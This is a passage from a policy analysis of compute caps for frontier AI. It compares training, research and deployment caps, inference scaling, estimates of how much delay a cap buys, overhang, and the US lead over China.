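Suppose a government caps training runs at C operations, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap produces as good a model as this many operations would have produced at the start:

C × g^t

If efficiency triples every year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years a training run at the cap will match a run 27 times as large at the starting efficiency. If a second cap, on research compute, slowed the gain to 1.5 times a year, the multiple would be only about 3.4. The 1.5 rate is an assumption, since no government has tried such a cap.

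| Years after the caps start | Training cap alone | Training and research caps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.4 |

With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, this is the difference between a model worth 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and one worth 3.4 × 10²⁶. The research cap only slows the increase. At 1.5 times a year, the permitted run would still be worth 27 times the original cap after a little over eight years.

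A research cap alone has the opposite weakness, because it lets a company put all its research compute into one training run. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, a company held to its current research total could stop experiments for a year and train one model with about ten times the compute of its last. Under a training cap alone, better methods would take about two years to give it the same advantage. Calero's training cap is a backstop against such a large run.

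Regulators could instead keep a single training cap and lower it as methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. The law would contain only one number, but officials would have to measure efficiency every year and overcome opposition to each reduction. The cap would also start to affect many smaller developers, who can afford runs of that size.

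### Many copies of a weak model, or a few of a strong one

Together, a capability ceiling and a raw deployment cap also limit the capability-weighted total. If no model scores above K, total use is at most D, and the weight w rises with capability, then:

W = Σ w(k) × F ≤ w(K) × Σ F ≤ w(K) × D

The earlier example used invented weights, w = 2^((k−160)/5), so a ceiling of 170 on k gives a maximum weight of 4. If total use is capped at 100 units, the weighted total can't exceed 400.

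The guarantee requires both caps, because w(K) can grow as companies build better models if there is no ceiling, and D can grow with the supply of chips if there is no limit on use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. A ceiling might keep each of those agents below the level of a top researcher, but it would not limit how many run.

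A weighted cap looks as if it should replace both, because it counts use and capability in one figure. But it sets no ceiling on capability. As a model's score rises, the permitted amount of use shrinks without ever reaching zero:

| Model's score | Weight | Permitted use under a weighted cap of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1 | 85 units |
| 170 | 4 | 21 units |
| 180 | 16 | 5.3 units |
| 190 | 64 | 1.3 units |
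| 200 | 256 | 0.3 units |

At a score of 190, 1.3 units could still run thousands of agents. Suppose 100 units is the work of 100,000 H100 chips, so that 1.3 units is the work of about 1,300. If each agent needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, as a model with 500 billion weights would at 100 tokens per second, and the chips average 40% of their peak speed, 1,300 chips could run about 5,000 agents. That is several times the number that attacked Hugging Face, and each agent would be far more capable than those were. A regulator who fears what a small group of such agents could do needs a ceiling as well.

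The ceiling and the raw cap are inflexible. To guarantee a weighted total of 85 with 100 units of use, the ceiling would have to be just below 159. A company then couldn't use a model that scored 160 even for one important task, whereas a weighted cap would let it do so if it cut back elsewhere. A weighted cap with a high ceiling keeps most of that freedom and prevents the worst cases.

The guarantee also applies to operations rather than results. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling very quickly. If a new model scores 170 with a third of the operations per answer, 100 units of use yield three times as many answers while the weighted total stays the same. A fixed deployment cap therefore loosens over time, much as a training cap does. A ceiling doesn't correct for this, so officials would have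 to lower the cap or raise the weights.

### Models that work for longer

A model can also gain ability after training by working longer on each task. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes the inference companies use to serve requests from the inference they use to help train new models.

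A cap on training compute limits capability less if developers can use more compute to answer each request. Ord cites estimates that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. Its developer could comply with MIRI's training ban and still match the performance of a model trained at Aguirre's much higher limit.

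The gains may be smaller than this in practice, because performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten. Companies need a lot of research and engineering to delay this plateau. The method also works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where the task has many steps. But OpenAI had already shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

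*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes the simpler assumption that doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Performance then depends on the product of the two. A training cap limits only one factor, so a regulator who wants to limit the product must also limit the inference compute used for each task.

A cap on total deployment limits heavy inference only when use is widespread. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to do its best work, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so the cap becomes stricter as inference matters more. But it does little to stop someone from using a lot of inference on a single answer. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are a trillion weights, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Leaving out small constants, training takes 10²⁵ operations and an answer takes 10¹⁵.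 Using 100,000 times the usual amount on one answer would take 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the training total and too little to notice in a company's overall use. A speed limit, like the one in Aguirre's pair of caps, comes closer to limiting this because it applies to each system, though a patient user could run the system for longer.

### Inference inside training

When companies use inference to train new models, they weaken a different set of rules. In the simplest method, a company trains its next model on a strong model's best answers. Ord also describes a cycle that could lead to much faster progress. The company lets a model work longer to get better answers, trains a new version to give those answers without the extra work, and repeats the process with that version.

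DeepMind used this cycle to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. The program started with a random network, which guided a search through possible moves. The search chose better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network had learned much of this skill itself, and reached 3,055 without any search.

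By October 2025, nobody had shown that the cycle works as well for language models as it does for Go, and Ord thought this was a reason for doubt. Most useful work has no exact score like the one at the end of a Go game. Ord also thought each round might take too long or need a larger model than the last.

If the cycle does work, a training cap that counts only the final run will miss the compute used to generate the training data. A cap on research compute would include both. A cap on external deployment would not apply, since no customer is involved, and a capability ceiling that applies only on release would come too late. Ord points out that the EU's AI Act would count the inference used to generate training data toward its training threshold, but that the duties begin only when a company puts the model on the European market. A company could therefore make its best internal model much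 more capable without outsiders knowing.

The cycle also removes the advantage that deployment caps gain when inference takes a lot of compute. Once a new model can give good answers immediately, companies can run many more copies within the same limit. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes a related point about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model gains abilities that one would not expect from its own training compute, so whoever sets a training cap has to specify whether the large model's compute counts toward the small one's total.

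### Evidence on inference since Ord's report

In the same month, Ord published *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed was its base. Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 percentage points higher on a mathematics benchmark. At the same answer length, the gap was only 6 points, so he attributed the other 28, or 82% of the gain, to longer reasoning. The share was 63% on a science benchmark and 92% on a harder set of mathematics problems. These figures come from one pair of models, and Ord wanted to see the comparison repeated for other companies and later generations.

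Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* questions how far the result extends, arguing that data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. If costs do fall quickly, heavy inference gives users early access to an ability that soon becomes cheap, and a deployment cap keeps that ability rare only briefly.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a problem with the measurement. An AI agent uses more tokens on a larger task, just as a person takes longer to write a whole program than to fix a single line. The post therefore compares an agent's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If the agent handles longer tasks at the same fraction of the human price, the gain comes from a better model rather than from inference scaling. The post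 suggests that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but this is a considered guess, as its charts use made-up data. If the guess is right, limits on building better models matter more than Ord's figures suggest.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show that better training and longer inference add to each other, which makes it riskier to cap only one of them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, and allowed 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens on the five main ones. Scores on difficult mathematics, cybersecurity and command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual limits, though they rose less on some other benchmarks. Newer models generally achieved more at large token budgets, because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

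The results also create a problem for capability ceilings, because a model could score below the ceiling when testers allow it a million tokens per task and above it when a customer pays for 30 million. The law would have to state the token budget along with the score.

Tools can have the same effect. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google built Big Sleep by connecting a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and how the system found a previously unknown software flaw. The paper adds that access to secret or specialized data could make a model more dangerous than its developer's tests suggest. A training cap doesn't account for either tools or data access. According to the paper, developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. A cap based on that question would cover more of the danger, but it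 would depend on the user's resources and time as well as on the model.

The log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published in November show its pretrained models improving again, whereas Ord considered a future in which pretrained models stayed at about GPT-5's level or improved slowly. Companies now gain from larger or better training and from longer inference, so the case for limiting both is stronger than when he wrote.

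The law has hardly changed in response. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that rules tied to pretraining could lose their force. In September 2026, Ansari's *Beyond Training* still found that the European, British and revoked American thresholds all count training compute but not inference. These thresholds only determine when the rules apply, and Ord notes that the EU's code of practice does tell developers to consider inference when they assess a model's risks.

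### What a second cap costs

Each additional cap needs its own measurements. According to Ansari, customers who train large models are few and easy to identify, while inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Monitoring those requests also intrudes more on users' privacy. Capability tests use a lot of compute if testers allow enough inference. On one coding benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with up to 30 million tokens per attempt, or as many as 15 billion tokens per model under one set of test conditions.

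A second cap can also give companies a new boundary to argue about. A single cap on all compute applies whatever an internal agent is doing. If research and deployment have separate caps, somebody must decide which one the agent's work counts toward, and the company will prefer whichever has room. Calero would count compute as research if the company controls it and research benefits from the output in some way. An agent that plans the company's finances might meet that test, since better planning could pay for more experiments. Counting doubtful work under both caps would remove the company's incentive to favor one, but the same operation would then count twice.

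Ord sees a similar drawback in a two-part threshold that would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also models above 10²⁴ FLOP that have had further training to make use of heavy inference. This would close part of the gap, but developers and regulators would have to agree on what counts as such training, and the rule would lose the clarity that makes a compute threshold attractive.

The two numbers can also conflict. Suppose a company may use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for research each year and up to 10²⁷ FLOP in any one training run. No run that finishes within a year can reach the training cap, so officials would be enforcing a cap that has no effect. Other conflicts could make the law impossible to obey. If one office raised the AI Futures Project's safety floor from 25% to 35% and another left the customer floor at 70%, companies would have to allocate 105% of their compute.

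Changing only one cap in a pair can weaken the other. Suppose a company presents a good safety case under Calero's plan, and its research cap rises from 100 units to 150 while its training cap stays at 10. If it was already using both caps in full, with one 10-unit training run and 90 units of experiments, it can now run 140 units of experiments but can't train a larger model. Its methods will then improve faster, so the training cap will limit capability less each year. Whoever approves the higher research cap should therefore review the training cap at the same time.

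AI Futures Project says in a note to its proposal that the customer floor alone would be enough to slow the frontier, as would the safety floor if it were high enough. The group recommends both because it thinks that together they balance safety and practicality better. But it advises governments to choose between these floors and a limit on the models that companies use for AI research, rather than impose them all.

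### When one cap will do

A single cap can work if it is in force only briefly. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after six months could match one that would have needed about 1.7 times as much compute when the cap was set. After three years, the figure would be 27 times. In an emergency, officials might sensibly impose a training cap within days and accept that better methods will weaken it, because designing a research cap could take longer than the emergency lasts.

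One cap may also be enough if it is very strict. AI Futures Project's stopgap is a customer floor of 100%, which would make a separate cap on companies' training runs or experiments redundant. Companies could still deploy existing models as widely as their chips allowed, so the floor would be enough only if the danger comes from new models.

In other cases, the danger depends mainly on one quantity. If a model could design a pandemic virus for anyone who asked, a single use might be disastrous, so limiting total use would be a poor substitute for a ceiling on capability. That ceiling could be enough on its own if testers gave the model as much inference and as many tools as an attacker might have. Job losses depend on how much work models do, since even a very capable model replaces few people if it does little work. A cap on total use, weighted by capability, could therefore limit job losses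 without a ceiling, if capability determines how many workers a model replaces.

A shortage of chips can also partly substitute for a second cap. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) forecasts that, if current trends continue, demand from AI agents will soon exceed the supply of computing and raise the price of frontier models. A government with a capability ceiling might then put off a deployment cap, since companies could not expand their use of models quickly anyway. But the highest bidders could still run thousands of agents during a shortage, and the same analysis forecasts that smaller, cheaper models will soon match today's frontier models.

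Relying on one of these exceptions would be risky for a limit that has to last several years. A government could instead pass both caps at the start and set the second loosely enough that companies rarely reach it at first. It would then learn how to measure the second quantity before much depended on the measurement, and it could tighten the cap later without having to pass a new law against an industry that already relied on the lack of a second cap.

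## How much time a cap buys

A cap buys time if a given AI capability arrives later than it would have without the cap. If a model that developers could have built in 2028 appears in 2030 instead, the cap has bought two years. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so every figure for the delay is an estimate. The length of the delay depends on how fast methods improve when researchers have less compute, what companies do when the cap ends, and how quickly developers outside the cap catch up.

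### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a researcher at MIRI asks how many past improvements a strict cap would have prevented. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models on which they built these two. For each one, he went back to the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper's experiments, and added up the results. He also estimated the combined speed of the chips. These are some of his figures, with the speed converted into H100s:

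| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Divides text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Runs part of a Transformer faster | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a training run's memory over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

Most of these numbers are tiny by today's standards. The experiments behind the Transformer used one 25,000th of the compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for one training run. Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, took almost no operations, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to test them. They did need many chips for a short time, so a limit on hardware could have stopped them even if a limit on FLOP would not.

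Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, on the order of 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s, half the size of the cluster that MIRI's draft would require owners to register. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

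The same data suggest that caps could matter more in future. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total each one took grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware required roughly doubled each year. Chips became only about 1.3 times more cost-effective each year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might then slow the search for new methods, though it would be only a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

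Barnett acknowledges several weaknesses in the count. Published papers leave out most of the experiments that failed and much of the later work that showed an idea still helped in a large model. He studied only pretraining and only models whose developers published their methods, so he could not include whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. These gaps make it look as if innovation needed less compute than it did. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, stopping bad experiments sooner and running smaller ones. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, so keeping half of them could mean keeping much more or much less than half of the progress.

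A larger problem is that people made all 36 discoveries, and their thinking, unlike an AI agent's, didn't use any of the compute that a cap would count. An agent that runs on a model with 500 billion weights and writes 100 tokens per second uses 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in less than five days, as many as all the reported experiments behind the Transformer used. Under a cap on research compute, agents would take compute away from experiments. But they might also choose better experiments, or find more of the ideas that take almost no compute to test. The history of human research can't show which effect would be larger.

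### A model in which progress follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), published four months after Barnett's paper, implies that less compute would delay progress by years. It measures capability by METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's spending on research compute also grew at a fairly steady rate.

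Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so a developer can raise Y with a larger training run or better methods. The second equation describes how fast methods improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times E's growth rate. If training and experiments keep their shares of research compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. For example, if compute goes from quadrupling each year to doubling, both growth rates halve.

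This requires a constant relationship between compute and the time horizon for any given set of methods. To test that, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used much the same methods for each size. On average, models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

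They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, which slows from about 2028. The slowdown in the forecast is financial, but a legal cap that slowed the growth of compute by the same amount would have the same effect in the model. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers reach the easier ones before the slowdown has had much effect. If the flattening in the test was real, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

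A fixed cap would be stricter than this forecast, in which compute keeps growing. In the model, methods would keep improving under a fixed cap, but by a smaller percentage each year. For example, suppose efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year when the cap began, and assume β is 1, which means each year's research adds the same absolute amount. After three years, efficiency would be 4.8 times its starting level, compared with 43 times without the cap.

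All of this assumes that compute, not labor, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out what they call a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating rate without needing more chips. As a check, they added human researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

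AI agents could increase the supply of labor much faster than hiring does. Under the same formula, with the values the paper uses for OpenAI, a cap that reduces compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year slows progress by 43% with ordinary hiring. If agents make the effective workforce grow tenfold each year, the cap slows progress by only 28%, and progress is still faster than it would be with human staff alone and no cap. The formula probably exaggerates how much agents would offset the cap, because it lets labor replace compute without limit, while agents need chips both to run and to test their ideas. But the paper leaves out labor growth from agents, which is the case that worries Amodei and the people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

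### Why the two studies disagree

Barnett asks whether researchers could have made a discovery under a cap, while Whitfill and colleagues ask how quickly discoveries would have come, so both could be right about the same laboratory. A laboratory limited to 10²¹ FLOP a month, for example, could have done the reported experiments for FlashAttention within one month. But if it had to try 20 ideas of that size before one worked, it would have needed a little over a year. Barnett would count the innovation as possible under the cap, while in Whitfill and colleagues' model the cap slows progress a great deal.

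The time-horizon study works from total compute and overall performance, so it includes the failed experiments and improvements after pretraining that Barnett's leaves out. Its weakness is that compute, staff, revenue and public interest in AI all grew together over those years. The trends in compute and performance would have looked much the same if talented researchers had been the limit and compute had mattered little.

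Better data could settle part of this. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to learn how much compute they use for each result they publish, and estimating how much training compute each innovation saves. A more direct test would be to give similar teams, of people or of agents, different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. Nobody has yet done this on a large scale. On current evidence, a strict cap on total research compute would probably slow the improvement of methods considerably but not stop it.

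### How fast methods improve

Estimates of past efficiency gains also vary. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, reports that a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, which Barnett rounds to three. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5 times a year from their own model, which also counts improvements made after pretraining, but their interval runs from about 2 to 37.

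The next table shows how long better methods would take to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute at each rate.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to make up for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, low end | 1.9 times | 3.5 years |
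| Whitfill and colleagues, central | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, high end | 37 times | 8 months |

The two central estimates agree well, which is some reason to use a figure of about three. But a regulator who needs a training cap to hold for three years can't rely on that figure, because across much of the plausible range, better methods would overtake the cap sooner. Both estimates also come from years when people did most of the research and had more compute every year. AI agents are already taking on more of the research, and a cap would limit the growth in compute.

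### Projections for floors and model age

AI Futures Project projected the effects of its allocation floors and its nine-month rule, using its forecasting model and the median assumptions of two of its members. It assumed the floors take full effect once AI has fully automated software engineering. A company then has the equivalent of a tenth of its compute for capability research, including leakage from safety research. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues' model, these projections include a period in which AI speeds up its own development.

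Most of the delay from the floors comes at lower levels of capability, while most of the delay from the nine-month rule comes at higher levels. This is probably because a fixed share of compute does more research as the agents using it improve, whereas the nine-month rule limits the agents themselves. Imposing the floors earlier would delay full automation of software engineering but would lengthen the more dangerous period after it by less.

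Whitfill and colleagues' model offers a rough check on the floors. Suppose a company's effective research compute drops fivefold, from half of its total to a tenth. If its total compute grows 2.6 times a year, the rate assumed earlier for the floors, research compute returns to its old level after 1.7 years. In the model, progress ends up delayed by the same 1.7 years, however long the floors last, whereas a fixed cap would add to the delay every year. AI Futures Project's model gives agents a larger role, so it can produce a different path, but neither model is based on data from a real slowdown.

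### Why a short pause can add no useful time

A year gained now may be less useful than a year gained later. Calero uses the term "critical window" for the range of capabilities just below a dangerous level, where preparation does the most good. For the risk of losing control of AI, the window is when models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to run informative experiments, and capable enough to help with the work. For unemployment, it may be when job losses have begun and voters are ready to support new benefits. Nobody knows exactly where the windows are, and Calero thinks people may not recognize one while they are in it.

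A short pause before the window mostly postpones the window, and can also shorten it if companies then make up lost ground. During a pause on large training runs, chipmakers and researchers keep improving chips and methods. This stored-up progress, called the overhang, lets companies quickly build the models they would have built anyway once the pause ends, so progress is faster than normal until they catch up.

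Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier models score 150 on a capability index, gain 15 points a year, and pass through a critical window between 155 and 165.

| Policy | Enter the window after | Leave it after | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Six-month pause, then the old rate | 10 months | 18 months | 8 months |
| Six-month pause, then twice the old rate | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
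| Rising cap, 5 points a year | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months |

In the third row, companies have fully caught up by the time they leave the window, and the pause has halved the time that mattered most. If the window had been much further off, companies would have caught up before reaching it, and the pause would not have changed the time they spent inside it. The slowly rising cap works better because it is still in force during the window. It also lets officials learn as they go and loosen the cap if preparation has stopped producing results at the current level of capability.

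A rising cap still builds an overhang when chips and methods improve faster than the cap rises. As the overhang grows, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and each has more to gain by breaking the rules. Calero suggests the problem could fade if progress eventually slows by itself, because ideas become hard to find, methods approach their theoretical limit, or delays in moving data between chips make larger runs impractical. Nobody knows when that would happen, but if the cap rises slowly until then, lifting it would release little overhang.

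AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that people often exaggerate this objection to slowing down. Progress can be faster later only if a government lifts the cap suddenly or companies evade it, and only if companies can then catch up to where they would have been without it. The second condition is doubtful. A developer learns from each large run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if the company did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and help with research. A company under a cap loses some of these benefits and can't recover them immediately. If it then progresses only at its old rate, a six-month pause delays everything by six months, as in the table's second row.

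How far companies would catch up after a cap ended probably depends on the kind of cap. When allocation floors ended, a company could redirect chips it already had, but after a ban on new data centers it would first have to build the data centers. AI Impacts admits that no good historical comparison exists, and advises governments to plan what follows a ceiling before they impose it.

Spending longer in the window also adds risks. Thieves have more time to steal a powerful model, and more developers reach the same level. Carlsmith also counts the risks people face from other causes while they wait. He estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from those causes at about 0.1% a year and the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and assumes that safe superintelligence could remove both. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI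 by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

### How far behind China is

An American cap would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so the time it buys depends partly on how far behind they are. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire cited a joint American and British government assessment that placed Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, claims that it performs about as well as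 the best American models.

These lags come from tests of released models and are less exact than they look. Companies release models in steps, so the measured lag depends on whether an analyst compares a Chinese model with the American one just above or just below it. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores. Measuring by release date also leaves out models that companies use only internally. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for these, based on its writer's personal estimate.

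Some comparisons make the gap look smaller because they measure something else. Epoch AI finds that the best models with public weights have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, but this compares kinds of release, not countries. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times cites a performance gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. A difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months, since a few points may take much longer to gain on a hard test than on an easy one.

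Researchers can only estimate how far behind China would be without American models to follow. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, based on leading American laboratories having about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, this should be worth a lead of about 13 months. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and efficiency triples each year, their combined growth is 13.5 times a year, and a 16-fold gap takes about 13 months to close. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a longer lead, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years.

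The institute attributes about six and a half months of the gap between the expected and measured leads to distillation, in which Chinese companies train on the output of American models. It had little evidence for this beyond a few cases such as DeepSeek's published experiments, but the practice is widespread. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had found that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. ChinaTalk mentions a later campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges.

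American companies have begun to hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has reduced the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Outsiders can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, which is what they need to train a model to write software.

Chinese developers could also keep following the US without distillation. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and Epoch AI suggests that just knowing something is possible leads rivals to try harder. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A ChinaTalk article therefore estimates that following the US saves China somewhat more than six and a half months, and that China would otherwise be 13 to 14 months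 behind.

### How long an American cap could last

If the US starts seven months ahead and both countries then advance at steady speeds, measured against today's frontier, the time until China catches up is the lead divided by the difference between the two speeds.

| American speed under the cap | China keeps its full speed | China slows to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 7 months | 12 months |
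| 25% | 9 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 70 months |

The last figure is meant to show how much the answer depends on the speed of Chinese progress when American companies slow down, which nobody has measured, and is not a forecast. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Those estimates imply that China would progress at one-third to two-thirds of its usual speed. Chinese progress could slow gradually, because Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they had matched them.

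ChinaTalk concludes, fairly optimistically, that limits on compute or on AI-assisted research would take away a good part of the US lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so halving US compute would shorten the lead only slightly. At the growth rates used above, the loss would be about three months. The argument is weaker for the strictest plans. The allocation floors, before any leakage from safety research, would cut American research compute tenfold. That would reduce a 16-fold advantage to 1.6-fold if Chinese companies divided their compute as before.

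Delaying the release of new models might not shrink the US lead, because Chinese companies would also have to wait to copy them. The delay would give the public more time to prepare for each model, but it wouldn't slow development inside American companies.

Export controls have less effect than supporters sometimes expect. Barnett thinks Chinese researchers already have enough chips to discover new methods, so denying them more would mainly limit the size of the models they can train and how widely they can use them. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls, together with less distillation, could give democracies a "commanding lead" by 2028. Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls would hold back, and its scenario is an argument for a policy rather than a measurement.

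An agreement that included China could last longer. Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half, if methods kept improving at their past rate. Methods might improve more slowly if the agreement also cut the compute available for experiments. He guesses that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, particularly if it lowered its limits as methods improved. He doubts it could do so for decades, because governments can't easily check what another country's researchers are working on.

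China might also have its own reasons to slow down. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each side then has good reason to match the other, whether it hurries or holds back. Chinese commentators quoted by Global Times see the American debate differently. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, dismisses the talk of slowing down as a way to keep competitors from catching up, and predicts that no company will slow down.

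If China doesn't join, the US has to decide how much of its lead it is willing to use. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, and wants to make the lead as large as possible first. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She fears that getting further ahead will become a permanent excuse for not regulating the speed of development.

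The lack of an answer also makes an overhang more likely. AI Futures Project tells skeptics that the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, but that would mean lifting the cap suddenly, when companies had the most unused compute to redirect. Congress could instead write a law that raised the cap in steps as the US lead shrank. Officials would then have to rely on estimates of the lead that can be wrong by several months, and the lead itself may be only seven months.

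## How the choice of measure changes what is limited

Any estimate of how long a cap would delay frontier AI development assumes that officials can measure what they have capped. The law has to say exactly what counts toward the cap, and companies then have a reason to move work into whatever it leaves out. Two caps set at the same number can therefore limit very different things, depending on what each one counts.

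### What goes into a training total

Suppose a developer builds a model with these invented amounts of compute, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Use of compute | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 | 8 |
| Post-training | 1 | 9 |
| Generating training data with a larger model | 2 | 11 |
| Building a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning | 1 | 12 |
| An earlier run that failed | 3 | 15 |
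| Training the larger model that generated the data | 40 | 55 |

The developer could honestly report anything from 9 to 55 units, depending on what the law requires it to count. Under a cap of 10 units, the model would be legal by the narrowest count but at more than five times the limit by the widest.

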